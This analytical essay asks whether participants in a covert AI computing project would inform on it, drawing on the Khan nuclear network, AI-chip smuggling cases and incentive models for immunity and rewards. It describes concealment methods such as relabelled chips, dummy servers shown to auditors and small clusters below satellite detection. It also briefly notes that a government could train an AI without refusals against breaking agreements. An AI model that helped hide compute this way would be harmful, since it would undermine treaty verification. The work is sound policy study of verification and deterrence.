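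These disclosures broadly fit this pattern. Meyer, at the edge of the network, could testify against the two men who had brought him the work. Tahir named seven middlemen from four countries. Libya's disclosure helped inspectors trace suppliers in 13 countries, though the inspectors also had other sources. The Tinner family was somewhere in between. Albright and Rietz call it a primary node of the network but by no means the only one, and it dealt directly with Khan, Tahir and SCOPE as well as with its own suppliers.

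Khan could probably have exposed more than anyone, but Pakistan let the IAEA send him only written questions. A person's position in a network therefore helps investigators only if the government holding him lets outsiders question him properly.

Montgomery has another reason for concentrating on hubs. He thinks the customers lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a job and cannot get from drawings. He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had all been unable to cut their development times significantly. If he is right, customers who lose the hub may be left with equipment they cannot make work.

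Albright and Hinderstein put more weight on documents. They think the key to the network's success was its library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, which let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Such files are easy to copy and hide, and could form the core of a new network even after an informant hands over his copy, because others may still have theirs.

Libya's unopened boxes support Montgomery's view, while Iran's progress supports Albright and Hinderstein's. Iran had more time and was ready to build a large number of machines by the mid-1990s, so the same drawings may have been more useful to it. Turning the hub could nearly end the danger from a customer like Libya, but it might come too late for one like Iran.

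### How likely was any one participant to volunteer?

There is no confirmed case of a knowing supplier coming forward voluntarily. From this, we can estimate an upper limit on how often it happened.

Suppose 50 people knew the network's purpose during the six years from 1997, when Libya received its first centrifuges, to the seizure in 2003. If each had a 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities in any year, the chance that nobody would do so over those 300 person-years is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make that outcome even less likely, so each person's yearly chance of going to the authorities was probably below about 1 per cent.

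This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of hearing from nobody would be 74 per cent.

The calculation assumes that there was no secret volunteer, that the number of people stayed constant, and that each person decided independently. All three assumptions are doubtful. The table gives the ceiling if each one fails in a particular way.

| Assumption | Highest yearly rate that fits the record |
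|---|---|
| 50 people, six years, no volunteer | About 1% |
| Friedrich Tinner volunteered | About 1.6% |
| An average of only 25 people knew | About 2% |
| The 50 belonged to 15 families or firms that each decided as one | About 3.3% for each family or firm |

Friedrich's case matters because he counts as a volunteer if he made the first approach, even if he turned for money or out of fear. There may have been other volunteers, since an intelligence service would normally hide them. Albright and Hinderstein say that American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, and some of that access may have come from volunteers.

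Albright and Rietz, who give the figure of 50, did not say that all of these people knew the purpose. Some joined only after Libya placed its big order in 2000. An average of 25 may be more accurate, although nobody has the records to check.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Friedrich told his sons about the CIA and expected them to join him, so one decision turned three people. The same ties can keep people quiet, because a son who goes to the police may send his father to prison. (The 15 families or firms in the table are only an illustration.)

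Even so, it is hard to raise the ceiling above a few per cent without assuming several secret volunteers. But we can infer little from this about how people would respond if someone approached them. The CIA recruited all three Tinners, and nobody outside the agency knows how many other suppliers it approached or how many refused. Participants who would never have volunteered might have been willing to talk to someone who already knew what they were doing.

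The estimate also leaves out the customers' own officials, who may have been more willing to talk. UN inspectors found the memo about Khan's offer to Iraq at the farm of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, after he defected in 1995. An insider may have told the Iranian opposition group about Natanz. Neither would count as one of Khan's suppliers, but such disclosures could expose the suppliers.

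### How this compares with other secrets

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes builds a simple model of how long large conspiracies last. He assumes that each of *N* people has the same small chance, *p*, of leaking the secret in a year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is *L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ). Leaks can be deliberate or accidental, but the model excludes discovery by outsiders.

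In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), an online exchange with the user nmrqip, Grimes (posting as drg85) accepted that the model needs a different formula when φ changes over time. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a more general formula. The calculation here isn't affected because it uses a constant number of people.

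Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimate assumes that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least 50%. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 leaks per million people a year, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 1 leak per 4,000 people a year.

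At these rates, the chance that at least one of 50 people would leak over six years is between 0.1 and 7 per cent, so the silence of Khan's suppliers is roughly what the model predicts. Even the FBI rate is about a fortieth of the 1 per cent ceiling.

But these rates depend heavily on whom Grimes counted. He deliberately favoured the conspirators by using the highest plausible numbers, which were 30,000 people for PRISM, the agency's entire staff, and 500 for the FBI laboratory. Most of the agency's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM. Counting only the 28 FBI agents who did the hair analysis at the centre of that scandal raises the yearly rate to about 0.4 per cent, and the chance of a leak among Khan's 50 suppliers to about 70 per cent. Twenty-eight is too few, because the whistleblower exposed problems throughout the laboratory. Still, the suppliers' silence can look either normal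 or surprising depending on the headcount, so the model's agreement with the Khan record is weak support for any particular rate.

Government employees also differ from Khan's suppliers. An FBI scientist who reports bad evidence may lose his job, but he can present himself as an honest employee. Most of Khan's knowing suppliers had been breaking the rules for years, so reporting the network would have meant reporting themselves.

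Both estimates are also limited because researchers can study only networks that somebody has exposed. Grimes acknowledges that this might make his leak rates too high, since secrets that nobody leaked are missing from his sample. For the Khan network, the bias could run the other way, because a network is more likely to grow large if nobody volunteers information early. If a supplier had gone to the police in the first year, the network might never have grown to 50 people or attracted this much attention.

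Even the Khan network is only partly exposed. In 2006, Albright and Hinderstein wrote that other key participants were believed to be at large, that members may have destroyed many of the records, and that investigators did not know whether they had found all the important workshops. If investigators missed any suppliers, none is known to have come forward since.

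## Who would have to help hide large-scale AI computing, and would they turn?

A hidden cluster of 10,000 AI chips would need help from about ten kinds of firm or person. Many of them would understand what they were handling better than the machinists at SCOPE did. But in recent chip-smuggling cases, as in the Khan case, most of the participants known to have talked did so after investigators had found them. A state that used its own firms would involve fewer outsiders who could talk, and it might finish before any of them talked.

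### The size of the example

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats large-scale use of AI computing as thousands of chips running for several months. One example would be 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but records from 2025 and 2026 give usable figures for the H200 generation.

Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 7 megawatts. The other server hardware, the network and the cooling would bring the total to 10 megawatts or somewhat more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites begin to detect data centres reliably at roughly that size.

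The price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 of the slightly older H100s works out to about $31,000 a chip, or $310 million for 10,000. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a California businessman ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million. If each held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the price was about $35,000 a chip, and the 1,250 servers needed for 10,000 chips would cost about $350 million. The building would be extra, and electricity would add only about $7 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

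An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second. A real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the whole cluster would do about 4 × 10^18 a second. It would pass the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement after about three days. A run of 10^26 operations would take about nine and a half months.

Staff numbers are harder to estimate. Covering one job around the clock takes about five people, allowing for days off and holidays. A site that always needs two technicians, an electrical engineer and a guard would therefore employ about 20 people. There might be another 50 to 100 researchers and managers, though this is a guess. Perhaps 100 people would then be in a position to know what the site was for, about twice the number of key people in Khan's network.

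### Ten roles and what each would see

The table lists the main roles. Some of the answers are guesses, because no state or firm has yet been bound by an agreement of this kind.

| Role | What it would see | Could someone deceive it? | Nearest counterpart in Khan's chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders, buyers' names and serial numbers, but not always the final site | Yes, about the final user; less easily if it had to track every chip | None close; the rotor was the hardest part, and Tradefin failed to make it |
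| Server assembler | The number and type of chips, the delivery address, requests for repairs | Yes, about the final user, but not about the product | SCOPE |
| Reseller | Who orders, who pays, where the goods go next | Sometimes | Tahir's front companies in Dubai |
| Shipper or warehouse | Weight, size, paperwork and sometimes an open box | Yes, unless someone looks inside | The shippers in Dubai and the owners of the BBC China |
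| Financier | Large payments and who makes them | Yes, because lawful purchases look much the same | The bank that accepted Marco Tinner's forged orders |
| Builder | The floor plan, cooling and electrical capacity | Yes, about the user, but the design would show that it was a data centre | Daniel Geiges, who had doubts about his work before he knew its purpose |
| Power supplier | A steady demand of about 10 megawatts | Yes, about the purpose | None, because Libya's plant never ran |
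| Data-centre operator | Every rack, and everyone who comes in | Not about the hardware; possibly about whether the site was legal | Staff at Libya's sites, who often did not know about the programme |
| Technical staff | The code, the data and the size of the training run | Only with difficulty | Urs Tinner, who knew how the parts fitted together |
| Host government | Permits, imports, grid connections and perhaps the whole plan | Only if the project were private | Libya, if the government ran the project; the United Arab Emirates, if it did not |

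The people in the first seven roles could mostly believe they were working on an ordinary data centre. Firms build and supply them all the time, so the cover story could be simple. Libya's suppliers needed a false explanation for strange parts, but a builder or a bank would need only a false name for the customer.

The operator and the technical staff would know much more. An operator can count the servers, and a researcher who trains a model has to know roughly how large the training run is. They would be unaware that the project was forbidden only if someone had lied to them about the site's legal status. The equivalent people in Khan's network were the Tinners, Tahir and Lerch, and none is known to have volunteered information except perhaps Friedrich Tinner.

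Some firms would also fill more than one role. A cloud company might buy the servers, own the building and employ the operators, which would leave fewer independent parties than the table suggests.

### How investigators caught chip smugglers

The best recent evidence on how such people behave comes from the smuggling of AI chips to China in breach of American export controls. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions, and Singapore has also brought a case. These cases are an imperfect guide because the accused were mostly businessmen trying to make money, many details are still allegations, and undetected smugglers may behave differently.

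Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation that became public in December 2025, is the best documented case. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned a Houston company called Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. He and the company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to MLex (2025). It is unclear whether he helped prosecutors with their other cases.

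The fullest account of how agents made progress is *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by an agent of the US Commerce Department. On 10 May 2025, a representative of a warehouse company told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on their way. The company's orders gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. But the representative had once watched workers open a shipment in which everything was marked "Nvidia", and had photographs.

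Two days later an undercover agent visited the warehouse and found two men covering the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand that does not seem to exist. The government detained more than $30 million worth of equipment. The people waiting for it thought the undercover agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million for its return, provided they could inspect it first.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly sent his own employees to do the inspection. By 28 May, one employee of the firm was working for the investigators. He told them that another shipment was in the company's office and sent photographs. Two days later he gave them the Nvidia labels that one of the alleged smugglers had told him to remove. Agents followed that shipment, 85 older chips worth about $663,000, and stopped it before it left the country. They arrested Yuan six months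 later.

According to Fox, agents approached this employee, and he was not helping in return for money or leniency. He may still have felt he could not easily refuse, because he was applying for permanent residence in the United States. Even so, he agreed to inform on his employer while the scheme was running, which very few of Khan's suppliers did.

One of the men who changed the labels talked only after his arrest on an immigration charge. His statement appears in *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), which concerns Fanyue Gong, the man accused of hiring him. Gong never explained the purpose of the work, but the labeller suspected that "it was not a good thing". He had learned from videos on social media that such products could not go to China, whereas many people would have had to learn about centrifuges from an engineer.

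Fox does not say what started the investigation, which was already under way when the warehouse representative spoke to agents, and it is unclear who contacted whom. But the representative's part fits what the SCOPE case suggested, that a participant who knows very little can still help investigators who are already looking. The employee's part supports another suggestion from the Khan record, that people who would not volunteer information may talk to someone who already knows about their activities.

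### The Super Micro and Singapore cases

A much larger case has produced less evidence of anyone turning. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretended to be their final user, and that a shipping firm then repacked them for China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That sum is well above the price of the hardware in the 10,000-chip example.

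The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. The defendants allegedly showed its compliance staff thousands of dummy servers and later set up some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. If this is true, some people at the manufacturer knew what was happening while their colleagues were trying to prevent it. Knowledge may have been similarly divided at SCOPE, where Urs Tinner knew what the parts were for and the machinists did not. So it is too simple to ask whether a server assembler as a whole would know or would turn.

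There is no public sign that a participant turned before the arrests. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, almost seven months after his arrest, under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw denies the charges, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says it is working with investigators. Prosecutors have not explained what first made them suspicious. It could have been the inspection, the audit or an informant they have not mentioned.

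The Singapore case may have begun with a volunteer informant. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*, the minister said that police had acted on an anonymous tip-off that did not come from a foreign government. The case concerned servers that entered Singapore and went on to Malaysia. Police charged three men with fraud in February 2025. In April 2026 they charged a fourth person, the finance chief of the company Aperia International. By then they had investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

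The tip could have come from an employee, a rival firm or a disappointed customer. If it came from a participant, that would differ from the Khan case, in which no supplier is confirmed to have informed on the network. The people who allegedly ran the business had good reasons to stay quiet. Singapore Law Watch's *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reports that prosecutors believe one of them had received an eight-figure dividend and another a seven-figure bonus. A clerk or driver at the same firm could have seen many of the same servers without receiving any of that money.

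Sellers who refuse an order can also help expose hidden computing. In a separate case in March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of trying to buy restricted chips and send them to China through Thailand. Nvidia said that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia has an interest in saying that its checks work. But a seller that turns a customer away still learns a name and an order size, and it can report them without admitting any wrongdoing. Reporting them would count as outside detection, because the seller never took part.

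The cases are slightly more encouraging than the Khan record. One employee informed on a scheme while it was running, a warehouse company gave agents what they needed for a large seizure, and somebody in Singapore sent a tip. But agents approached the employee first, and at least two of the three best-known breaks came from people who do not seem to have made much money from the scheme. None of the alleged organisers is known to have come forward before investigators reached them.

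### Would suppliers recognise what they were handling?

Malaysia's nuclear specialists struggled to identify SCOPE's parts from photographs. An AI server is much easier to recognise, because it is a finished product with a maker's name on it and many people in the computer trade have seen one. The warehouse representative and the labeller in New Jersey both knew what was in the boxes. The new labels may have deceived people further along the route, but whoever changed them knew there was something to hide.

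This makes it more likely that suppliers would know they were handling AI chips, but they would not necessarily know about a breach. A centrifuge part has few uses outside enrichment, so a supplier who recognises one has good reason to be suspicious. An AI server has many lawful uses, so to identify a breach, a supplier would also need to know where the server was going and whether its owner had declared it.

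The wording of the agreement could greatly affect who is able to recognise a breach. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites amounts to two ordinary eight-chip servers. A technician who saw a third server in an unmonitored building would have good reason to suspect a breach, even without knowing what the chips were doing. If the agreement limited only the size of training runs, the technician would have little to report, because the same servers might be used to answer customers' questions. Only the researchers and perhaps the operator could then recognise a breach.

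### Would there be enough time?

Khan's suppliers had been working on Libya's large order for about three years when the authorities stopped the ship BBC China. That was long enough for people to quarrel over money, become frightened or meet an intelligence officer.

A covert AI project might not last that long. Collecting the chips and preparing a building could take many months, but most of the people involved at that stage could believe the site was lawful. Anyone who knew it was not might have only the length of the training run to act. On the example cluster, that would be less than ten months for 10^26 operations and only a few days for 10^24.

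The smuggling cases suggest that this could be too short. Singapore's police charged the first suspects about 15 months after the alleged fraud began. Agents in New Jersey seized the pallets about 18 months after the wider scheme began. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the Super Micro case to around October 2023, about 29 months before prosecutors brought charges. Investigators probably knew something before these dates, and an agreement might bring in more investigators. But a project that stayed hidden for as long as any of these schemes could have finished a very large training run.

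The Khan record gives a rough idea of the odds. If 100 people knew, and each had at most the 1 per cent yearly chance of volunteering estimated earlier, the chance that at least one would volunteer within nine and a half months would be at most about 55 per cent. At a tenth of that yearly rate, it would be about 8 per cent.

Late disclosure could still identify the people responsible and let inspectors take the chips. But by then the owner could have copied the finished model to other computers. In this respect, a model is more like the weapon design Khan sold to Libya than the crates of centrifuge parts.

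### A state that used its own firms

Libya could not make centrifuges, so it had to trust dozens of foreigners. Many countries would be in a similar position with AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe the chip supply chain as narrow and easier to monitor than hidden data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives only four examples of companies that make cutting-edge chips: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC. A country without such a company would have to buy from independent foreign firms that are subject to other governments' laws. The comparison with Khan works best for these countries.

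It works much less well for the United States and China, which would have to be the main parties to any serious agreement. Each has its own chipmaker, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, along with large numbers of chips, builders, power companies and trained engineers. If one government directed all of them, the project would hardly be a multi-party breach. The participants might number in the thousands, but they would all work for a government that could reward, monitor and imprison them.

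Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced states the main threat to an agreement, so this is a serious weakness in the comparison. Baker and colleagues have a similar worry about whistleblower programmes. They regard these as simple and nearly ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they feel. A state might be able to rely on a few loyal accomplices.

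Loyal staff do sometimes turn, however. The Manhattan Project was a state project under strict military security, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a communist, and he was not trying to escape punishment or collect an unpaid bill. A rival government that wanted to know about a covert cluster would presumably look for people like him, but it would find them much harder to pressure than the CIA found a family firm in Switzerland.

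Chips that a country already owned when the agreement began would pose another difficulty, because the firms that sold and shipped them would have done nothing wrong and would have no reason to think about them again. Their sales records could still help inspectors work out how many chips the country should have declared, but that would not depend on anyone turning.

### Would the customer confess?

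Libya's disclosure revealed more than any supplier's, but it is the part of the Khan story least likely to happen again. Gaddafi wanted sanctions lifted, his programme was making poor progress, and the Americans and British had caught him taking deliveries.

A government with a covert cluster might have none of Gaddafi's reasons to confess. The cluster might work, and the government might believe the model it was training would give it a military or economic advantage. If the country were the United States or China, other countries would find it very hard to impose sanctions as damaging as those on Libya. A confession could also cause the other side to abandon the agreement and build its own cluster.

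A smaller state might behave more like Libya, particularly if someone seized its chips in transit. Like Gaddafi after October 2003, it would then have an expensive project that it might never finish and a secret that was losing its value. The seizure would have to come early, because a state that had already trained its model would have less to gain by giving up the hardware.

### Staff who fear the project

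One reason to expect more people to turn than in Khan's network is that some people who work on AI think the technology could kill everyone, themselves included. Khan's suppliers did not think that centrifuges would harm them or their families. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if developers build AI that outperforms people at every task. A researcher with that view might report a secret project out of fear for his own life, even if he had no quarrel with his employer and nobody had offered him anything.

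It is hard to say how often this would happen. Many researchers who worry about AI still develop it, often because they think somebody else would do it less carefully. Staff on a covert project could tell themselves that a rival country surely had one too. Peter Griffin justified helping Pakistan in much the same way.

A secret project would also choose its staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and firms obey the law. The people who most feared the technology would probably be among the first to leave. Those who remained would be more willing to break the rules and less likely to report others. So the survey's 38 per cent is a poor guide to opinion inside a covert project.

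The people who refused to join might be more useful. The same paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. A project that needed 50 of them might have to approach many more, and everyone who refused would know that somebody was recruiting. They would have committed no crime and would have no salary from the project to lose. Khan's network mostly avoided this problem by returning to people it had dealt with for decades, and a government might avoid it by choosing from its existing staff.

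Fear of AI would also influence people in some roles much more than in others. An electrician or a banker might have no strong opinion about it. If they suspected anything, they would probably do as Geiges did and weigh the risk to their job against the risk of looking foolish.

### Fewer chips and fewer people

A covert project may need fewer than the 10,000 chips in the example. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

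Other strong models have needed far less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The example cluster could do that in 12 days, and 1,000 chips could do it in about four months. They would cost between $31 million and $35 million and draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A cluster of that size might fit into an existing building, so the builder and the power company might see nothing unusual.

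Research can need even less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to make about half of the algorithmic advances behind two well-known models. No known method can find every cluster that small. But the paper adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project that wanted to match the best models would probably have to use more chips at some point.

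AI may also replace some of the people a secret project would need. The paper predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. A project that once needed 50 researchers might then need five. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could design AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government could also train its own system without this refusal.

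As the chain got shorter, it would probably lose the builder, the power company, the bank and some of the shippers first, and most of them would have known little. The operator and the remaining researchers would be the last to go. With five or ten such people instead of 100, somebody would be much less likely to volunteer information. But any one of them could probably describe the whole project. Among Khan's suppliers, perhaps only Tahir could have done that.

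## What rules would lead a participant to come forward early?

A promise of immunity to the first participant who reports can break up a secret project, but only if the participants fear discovery and trust the promise in every country that could prosecute them. Neither condition seems to have held for most of Khan's suppliers before 2003.

A participant has reason to report when the reward plus the punishment he avoids is worth more to him than the income he loses plus the risk of retaliation. In symbols, he reports if

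*W* + (*qF* − *L*) > *I* + *rK*

Here *W* is the reward, *q* is the chance that somebody else will expose the project, and *F* is the punishment he would then face. *L* is the punishment that remains if he reports, so full immunity makes it zero. *I* is the income he gives up, *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *K* is the harm it would do him.

Daniel Geiges, the engineer in South Africa who kept quiet to protect his job and pension, made much the same comparison. He had no reward to gain by coming forward and expected little punishment for staying silent. Conscience or fear of the project itself can outweigh these considerations, but governments have more control over rewards, punishments and what people lose by coming forward.

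### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms supply a secret AI cluster. Each still expects to earn $10 million from it and would pay a $50 million fine if the authorities found out. The first firm to report pays no fine but gives up the $10 million. If both report on the same day, a coin toss decides which counts as first, so each pays an average fine of $25 million.

With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, joint silence is worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $5 million to each firm. Reporting is worth $0, so a firm that fully trusts its partner keeps quiet. With a 30 per cent chance, joint silence is worth minus $5 million, and a firm should report even if its partner never would. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of discovery is 20 per cent.

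But few firms can trust a partner completely, and a firm that stays silent while its partner reports pays the full $50 million. If *p* is the chance that the partner reports, then with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, silence is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 50*p* and reporting is worth −25*p*, in millions of dollars. Reporting is better once *p* exceeds one in six. The partner can make the same calculation, so a small suspicion on either side may be enough to start a race to report.

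The table shows how the result changes with the rules.

| Who gets immunity | Chance of discovery | A firm should report if it thinks its partner's chance of reporting is above |
|---|---|---|
| First to report | 30% | 0%: it should report anyway |
| First to report | 10% | 17% |
| First to report | 0% | 29% |
| First to report, but only from $20 million of the $50 million fine | 10% | 78% |
| Anyone who confesses, however late | 10% | No level is high enough |

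If anyone could confess and go free, a firm could wait until its partner reported and then confess too. It would lose nothing by waiting, so it would have no reason to confess first.

Even if nobody expects discovery, a firm that saw a 29 per cent chance of its partner reporting would have to report too. But it has little reason to see that chance, because the partner would be giving up $10 million to escape a fine it does not expect to pay.

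The 78 per cent row assumes that immunity granted in one country does not apply in another. The first country waives its $20 million share of the fine, but the second still collects $30 million. A firm that trusted its partner would then report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 80 per cent.

Reports also tend to come late. A firm with only $2 million left to earn should report once the chance of discovery passes 4 per cent, rather than 20, but by then it has delivered most of the goods. A government that wants early reports could offer full immunity only until a fixed date, and smaller reductions in the penalty after that. It could also pay firms to report. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, a reward of just over $5 million would persuade even a firm that trusted its partner completely.

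### Making discovery more likely

The US Congress may soon make AI chip smugglers more afraid of discovery by passing the Chip Security Act. The bill would require a way to check where exported chips are, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do this, though the industry's trade association had called the idea potentially infeasible.

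*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits.

The deterrent may be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that a House committee's version of the bill made on-site audits only one option and called them "periodic" rather than random. An owner who knows the date can move the chips or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, put out dummy servers. An international agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice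 inspection of any site. But no member has used that right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, so a cheat might not fear it much.

### Immunity, and how far it reaches

Cartel law is the usual model for immunity. The US Justice Department first offered leniency to price-fixing firms in 1978, but few applied. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A firm can now reserve its place in line while it gathers evidence, but since 2022 it has had to report promptly after discovering the violation to qualify.

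Khan's suppliers had no such scheme, and there is no equivalent for AI chips. The closest the Khan case came to a race to come forward was in South Africa, where Johan Meyer agreed to testify before Gerhard Wisser did. But police had already searched Meyer's factory, so immunity helped secure his testimony but didn't lead him to report the network early.

The Tinners' deal with the CIA did not protect them in Switzerland. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this problem by promising in advance to honour immunity that any member grants. That would go further than cartel law, under which a firm that fixes prices on several continents usually has to apply for immunity from each authority separately. The promise would still not bind countries outside the agreement, where a smuggler might prefer to work.

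Many people would object to letting a guilty supplier go free. American cartel policy partly answers this by refusing immunity to a firm that coerced the others or clearly led the scheme. But in Khan's network, that rule would have excluded Khan and probably Tahir, who knew the most. With covert computing, a late report may be of very little use, so it seems better to exclude only those who used coercion and make everyone else hand over their profits.

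An informant may also keep supplying the project, as the Tinners largely did after they began working for the CIA. There was a case for waiting in 2003 because Libya had no rotors, but an AI cluster that keeps running while someone informs on it may finish training its model. Immunity should therefore require the participant to stop, unless an authority tells him in writing to continue for a fixed time.

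Written terms could also help at a later trial. A Swiss judge with a sealed copy of the Tinners' terms and a record of what they had supplied could have given them credit for cooperating without publishing either document. But the CIA would have had to trust a foreign judge with its secrets, and it might have preferred to let the trial fail.

### Paying for reports

The United States is considering rewards for people who report chip smuggling. The Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on 20 May 2026, unanimously according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a statement by its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, but Congress Docket's bill-tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, shows no vote by the full House. The act is not among the three chip bills that, according to Faisal's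 report, congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill, so it will probably need a vote of its own.

Under the bill, an informant would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of any fine the government collects because of the report. Foreigners could claim too. In the two-firm example, an award on one firm's $50 million fine would be between $5 million and $15 million. The money would go to individuals rather than firms, which should make it much more persuasive. A clerk has less to lose by reporting than the owner does, since he would give up a salary rather than the whole business.

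The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme for reports of financial fraud, which offers the same percentages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts its payments at more than $2 billion since 2010, and Baker and colleagues note that about $600 million of that came in 2023. These figures show that people will report their employers for money, but they are weaker evidence about the staff of a secret state project, who have more to fear than losing their jobs.

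The chip bill would reward only people who come forward before an official asks them anything. The employee who informed on Benlin Yuan's company in 2025 would get nothing, because agents approached him first. This rule gives the next employee a reason to act before agents arrive, though it may seem harsh.

The bill offers no immunity, though, and it refuses awards for information obtained by breaking criminal law. That could exclude a smuggler who learned about a scheme by taking part in it. The bill also excludes anyone on the main American sanctions and export blacklists. These limits make it better suited to clerks, drivers and warehouse workers than to someone like Friedrich Tinner.

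Compliance staff would face a further obstacle because in most cases they could claim an award only after reporting the problem inside the company and waiting 120 days. The rule gives the company time to correct itself, but it could delay reports from compliance staff, who check customers and are among the most likely to notice a false one. Officials would have another 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and open an investigation. These delays are long compared with the roughly three days in which a cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

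Paying informants out of fines would not work well against a government, which is unlikely to pay a fine. Even in an ordinary smuggling case, an informant whose tip led to the seizure of $30 million worth of servers might get nothing if no fine followed. The members of an AI agreement could instead set up a fund that paid informants for each hidden chip inspectors found. A reward of ten per cent of the chips' value would come to about $31 million for 10,000 chips. That would be a lot of money for one technician, and a group of governments worried about a secret AI project could easily afford it.

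Large rewards may attract false reports. The bill would require claimants to swear to their information under penalty of perjury, and officials could bar people who repeatedly submitted reports that were not credible. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. This is sensible, but true reports can be impossible to confirm. International inspectors never established whether the Iraqi memo about Khan's offer was genuine, so anyone who had supplied it might have received nothing. The rule also would not stop a rival government from planting a story to get inspectors into a sensitive site, because money would not be its motive.

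### Companies that report themselves

A company that discovers its own staff have broken the rules has to decide whether to tell anyone. Frits Veerman said people at FDO told him it would be better to burn Khan's letter than to let the police see it. They apparently thought disclosure would only hurt the company.

American export rules are now meant to change that calculation. Under guidelines that the Commerce Department revised in September 2024, a company that discloses its own violation halves the maximum starting point for its fine. Deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against the company. A company that reports somebody else's violation can also earn credit in any later case against it.

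Halving a fine gives a firm much less reason to report than cancelling it does. If each firm in the example could cut its fine to $25 million by reporting, a firm that trusted its partner would stay silent unless it thought the chance of discovery was above 70 per cent. The discount is also not limited to the first firm to report, so firms have less reason to race each other.

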